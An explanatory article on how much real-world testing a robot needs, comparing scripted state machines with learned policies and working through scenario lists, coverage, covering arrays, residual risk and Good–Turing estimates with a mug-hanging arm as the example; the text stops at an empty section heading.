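# Listing scenarios or learning from trials: how much testing a physical robot needs

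## Two ways to specify what a robot does, and why both need trials

A robot's behaviour is the relation between what its sensors detect and what its motors do. Engineers have two main ways of specifying it. For scripted behaviour, they write explicit rules, plans or state machines, with a response for each situation they expect. For learned behaviour, they record many attempts at the task, usually with a person steering the robot, and fit a mathematical function to the recordings. Scripts have long been standard in factories, where a robot repeats one task in surroundings that hardly change. Learning has become more common recently, largely because engineers hope it will produce robots that can work in homes.

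Either way, engineers have to test the result on a real robot. A trial (also called a rollout or episode) is one attempt at a task, from a set start to success, failure or time-out. Trials are slow because hardware can't run faster than real time and someone usually has to put everything back afterwards. *Rollout then Recycle* (Selvaraj, Uttini and Kuosmanen, 2026) describes 3,118 trials of learned behaviour on small robot arms. Before each trial, an operator reset the scene and moved the objects by hand, and some of the objects wore down over time. Simulated trials take less time and work, but a robot may perform differently on hardware than it did in the simulator. Engineers call this difference the sim-to-real gap, and they need real trials to measure it.

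### The mug task as rules

Suppose a robot arm stands between a table and a rack with pegs. Its job is to pick up each mug from the table and hang it on the rack by the handle. Manuelli, Gao and colleagues built a real system that does this (*kPAM*, 2019), and some of the details below come from it.

A script for the job could take the form of a finite state machine. Iovino, Förster and colleagues (2022), in *On the programming effort required to generate Behavior Trees*, describe such a machine as a set of states with transitions between them. Each state runs one piece of robot behaviour, and the effect on the world triggers the move to the next state. For the mugs, four working states will do to begin with:

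```
LOOK      photograph the table
          mug found?           yes -> GRASP      no -> STOP
GRASP     close the gripper on the mug
          mug in hand?         yes -> APPROACH   no -> LOOK
APPROACH  carry the mug to a point 10 cm from the peg
          mug still in hand?   yes -> HANG       no -> LOOK
HANG      move straight to the peg, open the gripper
          mug on the peg?      yes -> LOOK       no -> STOP
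```

The transitions back to LOOK let the arm recover from some failures without a person's help. With a purely sequential machine, as Iovino and colleagues point out, a person has to reset the robot and its surroundings after a failure and start the task again. Here, if the arm drops a mug and it lands on the table, the arm only has to look at the table again and retry.

Beneath each line lies more that an engineer has to settle. The 10 cm comes from Manuelli and colleagues, who specify the hanging of a mug as a small geometry problem. Write p_handle for the centre of the handle, p_target for a point on the peg, and T for the rotation and shift that the arm applies to the mug. Their program searches for a T such that

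T · p_handle = p_target

and that also leaves the top and bottom of the mug as close as possible to their intended positions. The arm first carries the mug to this final pose shifted 10 cm back from the rack, then moves in a straight line, which keeps mug and rack from colliding on the way. A follow-up paper, *kPAM-SC* (2019), criticises such hand-set intermediate positions as labour-intensive and hard to extend to more complex tasks. The system isn't rules all the way down, either: a neural network trained on labelled images locates the handle.

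Robot scripts are commonly written as either state machines or behaviour trees. A behaviour tree is a branching arrangement of actions and checks that the program runs through repeatedly at short intervals. Ghzouli, Berger and colleagues (2022), in *Behavior Trees and State Machines in Robotics Applications*, say that both describe "pre-defined missions with limited decision making". For example, no line above covers a peg that already holds a mug, so the arm will push the second mug into the first. An engineer can add a check for an occupied peg, and then another for two mugs with their handles hooked together, but the list of such cases grows quickly.

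### The same task as a learned policy

A policy is the function that turns what a robot senses into what it does. The state machine above is technically a policy too, but roboticists mostly use the word for a function learned from data, and the sections below use it that way.

To get such a policy for the mugs, a person steers the arm through the task again and again while a computer records the camera images and the movements. Each of these recordings is a demonstration. Engineers then fit the policy so that, given the image at some moment, it outputs the movement the person made at that moment. This is behaviour cloning. In its simplest form, with o for an observation, a for the recorded action and w for the adjustable numbers inside the policy π, the fitting procedure looks for the w that minimises

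Σ ‖π_w(o) − a‖²

summed over every time step of every demonstration.

This simple version can fail when people demonstrate a task in different ways. If one operator grips mugs by the left side of the rim and another by the right, the policy with the smallest squared error aims for the middle and closes the gripper on air. *LeRobot* (Cadene, Alibert and colleagues, 2026), which describes a widely used software library for robot learning, explains that recent methods therefore learn a probability distribution over actions, from which the robot can sample one complete way of doing the task. These methods also tend to output a short sequence of movements at a time. In reinforcement learning, an alternative to copying people, the robot attempts the task itself, and the training procedure adjusts the policy towards attempts that earn a higher score.

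The finished mug policy has no line of code that checks whether the mug is in the robot's hand. It may well respond to a dropped mug if the demonstrations included something similar, but nobody can find that out by reading the policy. An engineer also can't add a rule for the occupied peg. The usual remedy is to record more demonstrations with some pegs occupied and fit the policy again. A later section covers how many demonstrations a task takes.

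### What a database of behaviour holds

The recordings make up what one could call a database of behaviour. Its basic unit is the trial, and each trial is a table with one row per moment. In *RADAR* (2026), which describes a benchmark for policies that follow written instructions, a row holds three colour images of 640 by 480 pixels, eight numbers for the state of the robot, eight for the action, a time stamp, and an index number for the trial. For the mug arm the record might look like this:

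| Part of the record | Stored | Content for the mug task |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | at every time step | camera images, joint angles, gripper opening |
| Action | at every time step | the joint angles and gripper opening commanded next |
| Outcome | once per trial | mug hanging by its handle, or not |
| Circumstances | once per trial | which mug, where it started, who or what steered the arm, camera calibration |

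Selvaraj and colleagues released a collection of 3,718 trials, with about 26 hours of recording at 20 time steps a second. An average trial lasts about 25 seconds and fills about 500 rows, each with three images.

The outcome is the least certain entry because somebody has to decide what counts as success. Manuelli and colleagues counted a trial as a success if the mug was hanging on the rack by its handle at the end. Selvaraj and colleagues had an operator choose between success, failure and "suboptimal", which meant the goal was reached with a poor finish, and they acknowledge that each label is one person's judgement. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that a recording may stop before the task has ended. For example, the mug might have been about to slide onto the peg when the operator stopped the recording.

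### Scenarios, and how often they occur

A scenario describes a course of events that a robot may have to handle, including its surroundings and the other actors. An example is "A mug lies on its side with the handle hidden from the camera." This doesn't specify parameters such as the size of the mug and its distance from the rack. Once an engineer sets a value for every such parameter, it becomes a concrete scenario, which the robot can run as one test.

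The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which the makers intend the robot to work. For the mug arm, these might be an indoor setting, a rack in a known fixed position, empty rigid mugs, and no people within reach. The domain doesn't include how often each kind of situation occurs in real use. The operational profile gives these frequencies as a probability distribution. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025), which is about driverless cars, describes a design domain as an operational profile without the distribution.

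Two more terms describe what testing has achieved. Coverage is the share of a defined set of situations, or of program code, that the tests have exercised. Residual risk is the probability of failure in use that remains after testing and repair. Zhao and colleagues express it as the probability of failure in a scenario drawn at random from the operational profile. If engineers divide the scenarios into groups, and group i makes up a share s_i of real use and ends in failure with probability f_i, then

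residual risk = Σ s_i · f_i

For example, suppose 95% of the mugs have ordinary handles and 5% have very small ones. If the arm fails with 1% of the ordinary mugs and 40% of the small-handled ones, the residual risk is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.0295, or about 3% per mug.

High coverage doesn't imply low residual risk. Suppose the engineers sort the mugs into four groups, by handle size and by whether they stand or lie, and run one trial in each. Coverage of the four groups is then 100%. But this arm drops or misplaces two in five small-handled mugs and one in a hundred of the others. If those rates are the same for standing and lying mugs, the arm has about a 35% chance of passing all four trials (0.99² × 0.60² ≈ 0.35).

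### Three purposes of a trial

People run trials to supply training data, to find faults, and to estimate how often the robot fails. Software engineers have long separated the last two, calling the search for faults debug testing and the estimate acceptance testing. Zhao and colleagues say the key difference is the source of the test cases. In acceptance testing, testers draw cases from the operational profile, while in debug testing they typically ignore the profile and choose cases where they suspect faults.

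A learned policy needs trials for all three purposes. Engineers who write rules don't need demonstrations, but they still need trials to look for faults and estimate a failure rate, because the rules rest on assumptions about the physical world that may be wrong. With the mug arm, for example, Manuelli and colleagues found that the closing gripper often nudged the mug away from where the camera had seen it, which reading the state machine above would not have revealed. The camera sat on the arm's wrist and couldn't view the mug again after the grasp, and a shift of less than a centimetre could make the handle miss the peg.

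Since trials are expensive, it is tempting to make each one serve all three purposes. Often it can't.

Training data is poor evidence of a policy's reliability. The 600 demonstrations in Selvaraj and colleagues' collection can't show how often a policy fails, because they include only successes by design and a person was steering the robot. A less obvious mistake is to test the finished policy on the mugs and starting positions from the demonstrations and expect the same success elsewhere, since a policy could pass that test by replaying its recordings.

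He, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* that something close to this does happen. They studied the diffusion policy, a learned policy that starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into a sequence of movements. They trained one to grasp a cup, using a single demonstration at each of 30 positions spread evenly over the workspace, except for an empty square in the middle. Then they placed the cup between the trained positions, moved it slowly through the empty square and out of the camera's view, and showed the camera pictures of a cat and a dog. Every time, even with the cat and dog pictures, the policy reproduced one of the recorded sequences almost exactly. If it had generated new movements for new positions, its output should have fallen between the recorded ones.

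This is one task with very little data, and He and colleagues expect that policies trained on much larger collections may behave differently. They also measured only how closely the movements matched a recording, and make no claim about the quality of those movements. A replayed grasp can still work if the cup is close enough to a trained position, but hanging a mug on a peg requires more precision.

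Benchmarks can have the same problem. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) argues that the training and evaluation settings of LIBERO, a popular set of simulated robot tasks, inflate scores and reward memorisation. Some policies still made the grasping movement when the experimenters replaced the target object with an irrelevant one.

The remedy is to keep some situations out of the training data and test on those. *Physical AI* recommends holding out the task, scene, object or type of robot that the claim being tested is about. It notes that a random split of neighbouring video frames can't establish that a policy will work in new physical conditions. Two frames a twentieth of a second apart are nearly the same picture. A similar problem can arise with one version of the data from Selvaraj and colleagues, which stores every trial three times, once per camera. A careless split puts one view of a trial in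 the training set and another in the test set. To claim that the arm can hang mugs it wasn't trained on, the engineers need to test it with mugs that appear in no training recording, as Manuelli and colleagues did.

**Fault-finding trials as an estimate of the failure rate.** A tester who suspects that small handles cause failures will sensibly run half the trials on small-handled mugs. With the invented numbers above, the arm then fails in about 20% of trials, compared with 3% in use. The tester can correct for this by computing a failure rate for each group and weighting it by the operational profile, but only if somebody knows the profile. Once the engineers have fixed the fault, the old failure count no longer describes the arm. They can rerun the earlier trials as regression tests, which check that a change hasn't broken what worked before. But if they fixed a learned policy by adding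 demonstrations of the failed scenario, the policy has now been trained on that scenario, and success on it is weak evidence about any other.

Estimation trials are drawn from the operational profile, so most of them use ordinary mugs. If 5% of mugs have small handles, a batch of 30 trials will include one or two of them on average, and about one batch in five will include none (0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21). Random trials therefore tend to miss rare faults, but they are more likely to find the faults that users will meet most often. Zhao and colleagues caution that neither approach is better at finding faults under all conditions.

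Training other programs is the most promising way to reuse test trials, and it is why Selvaraj and colleagues published their recordings. Their failed trials are poor examples for a robot to imitate, but they can help train a program to recognise failure or to predict what a movement will lead to. However, the researchers cut successful trials at the moment of completion and let failed ones run until the operator stopped them, so a program could learn to recognise failure from the length of the clip. They also didn't record where the objects started, which makes it hard to check later whether a test position is new. Researchers can use a trial first to estimate failure and then for training, but any policy trained on it needs new trials for its own test, because results on trials it has already seen are poor evidence of how it will perform in new situations.

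## Writing the scenario list and counting its size

The state machine for the mug arm had no response for an occupied peg, and an engineer could easily miss this until two mugs collided. Engineers try to find such gaps beforehand by writing a scenario list, which records the situations the robot may encounter. Every entry then needs a response in the script and at least one test. A team that trains a policy can use the same list to decide which demonstrations to record and which situations to hold back for testing.

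Most of the method comes from work on driverless cars. In *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018) point out that manufacturers can't afford to drive a highly automated car far enough to prove it safe. They propose deliberately varying the test situations instead, and documenting how each one came about.

### From a sentence to a runnable test

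Different people need different things from the list. Safety experts discuss hazards in ordinary language, while a simulator needs numbers in a fixed format. An engineer who writes a requirement wants a range of values over which the robot has to work, and a tester needs single values, because nobody can repeat a test that only specifies a range. Menzel and colleagues found these demands contradictory and proposed three levels of description: functional, logical and concrete. Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2025), in *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving*, add an abstract level between functional and logical, which goes back to a definition from 2021. For the mug arm, one entry could look like this:

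| Level | What the engineers decide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | which situation to put on the list | the arm hangs up a mug that stands close to another mug |
| Abstract | which relations must hold, and in what order | the second mug touches the first after the gripper closes and before the arm lifts |
| Logical | which quantities vary, and over what range | handle opening 10–60 mm, gap between mugs 5–55 mm, and so on |
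| Concrete | one value for every quantity | handle opening 25 mm, gap 10 mm, and so on |

At the functional level, the main task is agreeing on a vocabulary. In Menzel and colleagues' example, a car follows a truck around a curve in the right lane of a two-lane motorway. If the vocabulary also contains "three-lane motorway" and "straight", engineers can create more scenarios by swapping terms. The right vocabulary depends on the design domain. A system that parks cars in a garage needs words for the building's layout but may not need any for the weather.

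An abstract scenario specifies what must happen but not how to bring it about. Many starting arrangements could lead to the second mug touching the first, and a program has to solve the scenario's constraints to find one. Solving them can be slow, and Neurohr and colleagues point out that for some logics no general procedure can do it. But a program can use the same formula to check whether the event occurred in a recorded trial. Neurohr and colleagues consider logical scenarios unsuitable for this.

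Abstract scenarios can also be very compact. If the second mug may or may not get a nudge at each of ten moments, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible courses of events. One short constraint can cover them all, whereas a logical scenario needs parameters that specify whether each nudge happens. Neurohr and colleagues expect that in practice engineers can describe the same situations either way, so the choice depends mostly on effort.

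At the logical level, every term is expressed in quantities. For example, "follows" becomes the condition that the truck's position along the lane is greater than the car's. Engineers can also attach a probability distribution to each range, which gives them part of the operational profile, and they can add conditions that link one range to another. According to Neurohr and colleagues, practitioners have made little use of such conditions, and the industry's standard file format left them out. They would be useful for the mug arm, because a program that picks values independently will eventually combine a 55 mm handle with a mug 50 mm tall.

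The last step, fixing the values, is easy and takes far less time than running the resulting scenarios. Neurohr and colleagues report that drawing thousands of concrete scenarios from a logical one usually takes seconds.

### How many concrete scenarios there are

A range of real numbers contains infinitely many values, so the number of concrete scenarios depends on the step size that the engineers choose. *SceML* (2021), which presents a graphical language for describing scenarios, gives a small example in which a car turns right at an intersection while a bicycle crosses the street. The lane is 2.5 to 3.5 metres wide, the car moves at 1.0 to 2.0 metres per second and the bicycle at 0.8 to 1.2. With steps of 0.1, this gives 11 × 11 × 5 = 605 concrete scenarios. Halving the steps gives 21 × 21 × 9 = 3,969.

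Three quantities don't go far in describing a real task. For the mug arm, a modest list might have eight:

- height of the mug
- size of the handle opening
- weight of the mug
- distance from the rack
- angle of the handle to the camera
- gap to the next mug
- brightness of the light
- which peg the arm should use

If each takes five levels, the number of combinations is

5⁸ = 390,625

At two minutes per trial, including the time to put everything back, running every combination once takes 781,250 minutes. That is about 13,000 hours, or a year and a half without a break, for only one functional scenario. One trial can also miss a problem, because an arm that fails in 40% of trials under some combination will pass a single trial more often than not. Running each combination ten times would take about 15 years.

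Small changes to the list can change this figure greatly. With four levels per factor, the count drops to 65,536, or about three months of trials, and with six it rises to almost 1.7 million. A ninth factor with five levels would multiply the count by five. Removing impossible combinations reduces it much less. If the tallest handle doesn't fit on the shortest mug, the engineers can cross out one in 25 scenarios, which leaves 375,000.

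### Merging values that should behave alike

Engineers can shorten the list by sorting values into equivalence classes and testing one value from each. If the camera finds handles equally well in any light above a certain level, the five levels of brightness can become two classes, dim and bright. If the engineers can reduce four of the eight factors to two classes each, the count falls to 5⁴ × 2⁴ = 10,000, or about two weeks of trials. Testers often add values just on either side of each boundary, in case the boundary is in the wrong place.

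The method works only if the robot behaves the same way throughout a class, or at least fails in the same way. *Situation coverage* (Alexander, Hawkins and Rae, 2015) calls this a uniformity hypothesis, and engineers need a reason to believe it. With a script, they can look for boundaries in the code, such as a rule that switches to a different grasp for mugs above a certain height. They still have to guess at boundaries that come from physics, such as the weight at which a mug begins to slip. A learned policy has no such rule to read. The cup-grasping policy that He and colleagues studied, which replayed its recordings, may have changed its behaviour abruptly somewhere between two recorded positions, and nothing in the scenario list would indicate where.

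### Covering pairs and larger combinations

Engineers can also shorten the list by keeping all five levels of every factor but testing only some of the combinations. In pairwise testing, they choose trials so that for any two factors, every combination of their levels occurs at least once. This is enough if every failure depends on at most two factors.

Eight factors form 28 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of levels, which makes 700 combinations. A single trial sets all eight factors, so it covers 28 of the 700. A suite that covers all 700 needs at least 700 / 28 = 25 trials.

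Mathematicians call such a suite a covering array. Colbourn defines it as a table with N rows (the trials) and k columns (the factors), where each column has v possible symbols (the levels). The array has strength t if, for every set of t columns, each possible combination of symbols appears in at least one row. It therefore needs at least vᵗ rows, which for pairs of five-level factors is again 25.

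Eight factors need more than the minimum of 25 trials. SBA Research's *table v5 t2 N25* lists 25-trial suites for up to six factors, and according to *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (2019), the smallest suite for seven factors has 29 trials. Eight factors need at least 29 too, because deleting one factor's column from an eight-factor suite leaves a valid suite for seven.

An upper limit comes from a simple construction with seven levels, numbered 0 to 6. Take every pair of numbers a and b from 0 to 6, which gives 49 trials. In each trial, set

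level of factor j = (a + j·b) mod 7, for j = 0, 1, …, 6

and give the eighth factor the level b. Because 7 is a prime number, the levels of any two factors determine a and b, so each combination of two levels occurs exactly once. The mug arm has only five levels per factor, so wherever the table has a 5 or a 6, the engineers put in any of the other five. The smallest pairwise suite for the mug arm therefore has between 29 and 49 trials and takes between one hour and an hour and forty minutes.

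That is a huge saving on a year and a half, and it comes at a price. Suppose the arm can hang a mug as long as its estimate of the handle's position is off by no more than 8 mm. A small handle adds 3 mm of error, dim light adds 3 mm, and a close neighbour that bumps the mug during the grasp adds another 3 mm. Any two of these together make 6 mm, which the arm tolerates. All three make 9 mm, and the mug falls. With two levels for each factor, and the choice of peg as a fourth factor, this is a complete pairwise suite:

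| Trial | Handle | Light | Neighbouring mug | Peg | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | small | dim | far | lower | 6 mm |
| 2 | small | bright | close | upper | 6 mm |
| 3 | ordinary | dim | close | upper | 6 mm |
| 4 | ordinary | bright | far | upper | 0 mm |
| 5 | ordinary | bright | close | lower | 3 mm |

Every pair of columns contains all four combinations. The arm passes all five trials, but none of them puts a mug with a small handle next to another mug in dim light. Failures that need all three conditions seem plausible for robots in particular, because small errors in seeing, grasping and moving add up until they exceed some physical tolerance.

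Covering every combination of three factors would catch this one. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes covering arrays for software testers, says that this four-factor case needs at least five trials to cover all pairs and that eight are enough to cover all triples. The number of trials rises faster for the full mug list. Adding a third number, c, to the construction above makes the level (a + j·b + j²·c) mod 7, with the eighth factor taking the level c. The resulting suite of 7³ = 343 trials covers all triples. Adding a fourth number in the same way covers all combinations of four factors.

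| Every combination of | Trials needed, at least | Trials that suffice | Time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| two factors | 29 | 49 | 1 to 1.6 hours |
| three factors | 125 | 343 | 4 to 11 hours |
| four factors | 625 | 2,401 | 21 to 80 hours |
| all eight factors | 390,625 | 390,625 | 13,000 hours |

Engineers who use ready-made arrays may run more trials than they need. NIST's *Table for CA(4,k,6)* uses 3,007 trials to cover combinations of four among eight factors with six levels each, although the construction above covers seven levels with 2,401. The statistician Ulrike Grömping also notes in *Covering Arrays for Practitioners* that NIST's arrays are sometimes much larger than the best known. Running 600 unnecessary trials on a robot arm takes 20 hours, whereas each unnecessary software test takes only a fraction of a second.

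These suites also rely on a second assumption that fails for robots, that a fault appears every time the right levels are combined. A pairwise suite may contain the pair that triggers the fault only once. If that pair makes the arm fail in 40% of trials, the suite has a 60% chance of missing the fault. Repeating the suite five times lowers that chance to about 8% (0.6⁵) but requires five times as many trials.

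### Situation coverage

Alexander and colleagues propose measuring how many kinds of external situation the robot has been through, which they call situation coverage. Coverage of the program code can't reveal a missing response. For example, if a delivery robot's software distinguishes dry, wet and icy roads, a tester can run every line of it without noticing that it has no plan for snow.

Their worked example is a simulated driverless car. They classify road junctions by which of the four compass directions the arms point in, giving 2⁴ − 1 = 15 shapes, and choose four types of road user: car, bicycle, heavy goods vehicle and pedestrian. If the car must encounter each shape and each type at least once, the list has 15 + 4 = 19 items. If it must encounter each type at each shape, the list has 15 × 4 = 60 items, which is more demanding and, they think, more useful.

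Alexander and colleagues acknowledge that a tester could tick all 60 boxes and still miss a dangerous fault. Suppose the car's software ignores the length of other vehicles, and the car turns into the path of a long truck that is still clearing the junction. The list requires the car to meet a truck at every junction shape, but it doesn't specify the trucks' directions, speeds or timing, so a tester could complete it without ever producing the collision. They recommend ticking a box only if the encounter took place during the run, since the truck and the junction could be on the same map without the car meeting the truck there. They also want testers to use other measures alongside this one, and to have a theory of why the boxes divide the world sensibly.

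A later experiment by two of the three gives some reason for caution. Hawkins and Alexander (2019), in *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, planted seven faults in the software of a simulated car and generated road maps to expose them. They sorted the maps by three distances, such as the one from the start to the destination, with six levels for each, which made 6³ = 216 cells. When they compared sets of maps with different coverage, between 38% and 68%, coverage accounted for only about 17% of the variation in how often runs revealed a fault. The result may say more about the car than about the method. The planted faults were easy to find, and the car had an accident in about a third of runs even without them. (A later section compares the method with random testing.)

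### Where to put the cut-offs

Hawkins and Alexander call their choice of six levels arbitrary. Zhao and colleagues give arbitrary cut-offs for continuous quantities as one reason to distrust coverage figures for driverless cars.

The same effect occurs with the mug arm. Suppose the engineers have run ten trials, with handle openings of 12, 14, 17, 19, 22, 24, 26, 28, 33 and 38 mm. If they divide the range from 10 to 60 mm into five equal classes, the trials fall into the first three, and coverage is 60%. A colleague who expects trouble with small handles puts the cut-offs at 15, 20, 25 and 30 mm. This also makes five classes, but the same ten trials now cover all of them.

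The number of classes matters as much as their position. In their main experiment, Hawkins and Alexander ran one map per cell and filled about 170 of the 216 cells, or roughly 80%. If they had chosen ten levels per distance, there would have been 1,000 cells, and the same 170 maps could have filled at most 17% of them.

Neither choice changes the robot. Engineers could defend a cut-off by showing that the robot's behaviour changes there, but this takes trials too, and that point may shift when they change the gripper or retrain the policy. A coverage figure should at least come with its cut-offs and a record of whether the engineers chose them before or after seeing which trials had been run.

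### Searching for the worst cases

A grid of fixed levels can also miss the worst cases. *Clustering-based Criticality Analysis for Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) cites work by Mori and colleagues in which a grid missed scenarios more critical than any of those simulated. If the mug arm fails only when the handle points 40 degrees away from the camera, a grid with steps of 30 degrees will miss the failure.

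Engineers can instead let a program search the ranges. The program runs a concrete scenario, scores how close the robot came to failing, and uses the scores to choose the next scenario. For the mugs, the score could be the clearance in millimetres between the handle and the tip of the peg, and the program would move towards smaller clearances. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a review of such methods, also describes an earlier step in which people use experience and the design domain to judge which functional scenarios are likely to be critical.

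A search works best when near misses surround the failures. For example, the clearance may shrink steadily as the handle turns away, and the program can follow that trend to the failure. Trials look fine until the peg is occupied, so the clearance score can't guide the search to that failure. Searches also need many runs, so engineers usually do them in simulation, where some of the failures found may exist only in the simulator. As with other fault-finding trials, the failure count doesn't measure how often the robot will fail in use.

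### What developers do in practice

All these methods assume that someone has built the scenarios. Ortega, Parra and colleagues analysed interviews with 14 experts on indoor mobile robots to find out why many developers don't build them (*Composable and executable scenarios for simulation-based testing of mobile robots*, *Frontiers in Robotics and AI*, 2024). They identify the enormous variability of scenarios as a major barrier to testing in simulation.

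Part of the problem is the effort of modelling a building for simulation. Manufacturers often supply models of the robot and its sensors, but developers usually have to model the surroundings themselves, with 3D design tools that take a long time to learn. Two-thirds of the participants had tried to copy a real environment, and most of their models consisted of walls, sometimes with furniture. Yet the participants named doors, moving obstacles and changes in lighting among the things that cause trouble. One participant had weighed the long-term benefit of a simulation and concluded that it usually "required too much effort", and smaller teams often test only on the real robot.

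The other part is that every test seems to need its own scenario. A developer tuning the navigation settings may need only a plain corridor, while another testing robustness wants people walking through it. Developers build these scenarios ad hoc and leave much of the purpose and expected result unstated, which makes them hard to reuse for the next test. Ortega and colleagues recruited only 14 participants, through their own professional network, so the study can't show how common these habits are. But the complaints are specific, and they fit the arithmetic above, where each new factor multiplies the length of the list.

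To solve this, the researchers built a set of small languages that let a developer add, say, a door to an existing floor plan without rewriting the plan. When they tried them on a widely available navigation package for a mobile robot, they found configuration errors that had gone unnoticed despite frequent use. This was a single small trial by the people who built the tools, but it suggests that testing even a short list of deliberately varied scenarios can reveal faults that everyday use doesn't.

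### What a list is good for

Even a list that covers a tiny fraction of the combinations has a practical advantage over letting the robot work and seeing what happens, because engineers can repeat a test from it. In Hawkins and Alexander's simulator, two stored numbers are enough to reproduce a run exactly. Repetition is less exact on a real arm. An operator can put the same mug back on the same mark, but the gripper will touch it slightly differently each time. Neurohr and colleagues distinguish a concrete scenario, which fixes the starting conditions before the run, from the course of events that results. A physical test repeats only the starting conditions, so passing once after a repair is weaker evidence than it would be for ordinary software.

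Engineers can also trace a failure back to the scenario list, because each concrete scenario comes from a logical one, which comes from a sentence on the list. *A Concept for Semi-Automatic Configuration of Sufficiently Valid Simulation Setups* (2024) counts this link to the original use case as a benefit of the levels. If the arm drops a mug in the trial with a 25 mm handle and a 10 mm gap, the engineers know that the entry about neighbouring mugs needs work, and they can vary the gap and the handle separately to find the cause. ISO 26262, the safety standard for car electronics, requires much of the paperwork needed for this tracing. As Menzel and colleagues summarise it, every test case needs an identifier, a reference to what it verifies, the preconditions, the environmental conditions, the inputs over time and the expected behaviour.

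The expected behaviour makes an audit possible. Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder (2016), in *Intelligent Agent-Based Stimulation for Testing Robotic Software in Human-Robot Interactions*, tested a simulated robot that hands table legs to a person. They wrote down four requirements. The robot must release a leg if its sensors indicate that the person is looking at it, pulling on it and has a hand on it, and must keep hold of it if any of the three is missing. It must not close its hand when the person's hand is too close, and its joints must move at less than 0.25 radians per second. The last two come from published ISO standards.

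Their test generator first produces an abstract sequence, such as "ask for a leg, signal readiness, look at the leg", and then draws details such as the angle and distance of the person's head from set ranges. During each run, four small programs monitor the robot, one for each requirement, and each records how often its requirement applied. An inspector who has never seen the robot can use these records to find a requirement that never applied in any test. The inspector can't use them to find a situation missing from both the requirements and the list. Finding one takes the methods in the next section.

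## Finding what the list leaves out

Engineers can't design a test for a situation that none of them has thought of. Koopman (2018) gives this as a weakness of both simulators and closed test tracks in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a set of slides on driverless cars. To find situations missing from the list, engineers need a record of what happens in the world, such as video of a kitchen table where people put down their mugs, or logs from cars with human drivers. They sort the recorded encounters by type and look for any that fit nothing on the list.

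The same record lets them estimate how much is still missing, although nobody can describe the missing situations yet.

### How long a rare situation takes to turn up

Suppose one type of situation makes up a share p of all encounters. The chance that it is absent from n independent encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, engineers need

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

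For a type that occurs once in 10,000 encounters, n is about 30,000. A 99% chance of seeing it at least once takes about 46,000 encounters. At two minutes each, the mug arm would need 1,000 hours to go through 30,000 encounters itself. But the robot doesn't have to act, because a camera above the table can record encounters while people use the mugs.

In *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) treat finding every scenario type as the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many football stickers someone has to buy to fill an album when some stickers are rarer than others. They start from driving data already sorted into types, with a count for each. Then they add an imaginary undiscovered type with a probability they choose, and shrink the other probabilities so the total stays at one. A computer draws types at random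 until it has drawn each at least once, and repeats the process many times to find how many draws are enough in 95% of cases.

They tried four collections, three invented and one modelled on real American traffic data. When an undiscovered type occurred once in 10,000 encounters, three of the collections needed about 30,000 encounters, whether they had 6 known types or 45. The fourth needed about 48,000 because it contained 15 other types that were nearly as rare, and any of these could be the last to appear. However, the number of encounters needed grows slowly as the number of rare types increases. If k types each occur once in 10,000 encounters, the collector needs roughly 10,000 × ln(k / 0.05) encounters, which is 46,000 for five types and 76,000 for a hundred.

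Hauer and colleagues consider an invented collection of 50,000 encounters. They conclude with 99% probability that no undiscovered type as common as one in 10,000 exists, since 46,561 encounters would have been enough. This is slightly too strong, because the calculation gives the chance of seeing such a type if it exists. The chance that it exists also depends on how plausible it was beforehand. The collection would need to be about ten times larger to support the same conclusion about types that occur once in 100,000 encounters.

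The method assumes that encounters are independent and that the probabilities stay the same. Neither assumption holds well for real recordings. An hour of rain produces hundreds of encounters with wet roads but is only one sample of the weather. The recordings also have to come from the places where the robot will work. As Hauer and colleagues point out, more driving in the flatlands is unlikely to reveal what happens in the mountains. They also have no rule for deciding how rare a type has to be before it no longer matters, so somebody still has to make that decision.

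When engineers find a new scenario type in the recordings, they can add it to the list, but the recording may not work as a test. In one of Hauer and colleagues' examples, a car changes lanes into a gap and comes too close to another car. In the same traffic, a more cautious version of the software never changes lanes, so the recording no longer tests anything of interest. The engineers have to generate new concrete scenarios for each version.

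### What the types seen only once reveal

The coupon calculation needs a guess at how rare the missing type is. The Good–Turing estimate doesn't. Alan Turing developed the idea during his wartime codebreaking, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. If n encounters include f₁ types that occurred exactly once, then

probability that the next encounter is of a new type ≈ f₁ / n

If 40 types occurred exactly once in 10,000 encounters, the chance that the next encounter is of a new type is about 0.4%. At that rate, an arm that hangs 100 mugs a day would encounter a new type about every two and a half days.

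This works because the next real encounter is in nearly the same position as one removed at random from the record of 10,000. The removed encounter's type is missing from the remaining 9,999 if that type occurred only once, which is true of 40 encounters in the record.

If another 15 types occurred exactly twice, the estimate's standard error is about √(40 + 2 × 15) / 10,000, or 0.08 percentage points, so anything from 0.24% to 0.56% would be unsurprising. If every type has occurred at least twice, the estimate is zero, but that doesn't prove that the list is complete.

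The estimate also gives only the total probability of everything unseen. The 0.4% could be 40 types that each occur once in 10,000 encounters, or 4,000 types that each occur once in a million. At 100 mugs a day, most of the first group would turn up within a few months, but the second would take decades. The estimate doesn't predict whether the next surprise will be a mug with a spoon in it or a child's hand on the rack.

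Like the coupon calculation, Good–Turing assumes independent encounters from an unchanging world. The estimate also depends on how people label encounters. If one person labels an encounter "mug with spoon" and another labels a similar one "mug with cutlery", the record contains two types seen once instead of one type seen twice, which raises the estimate.

### How the sorting changes the answer

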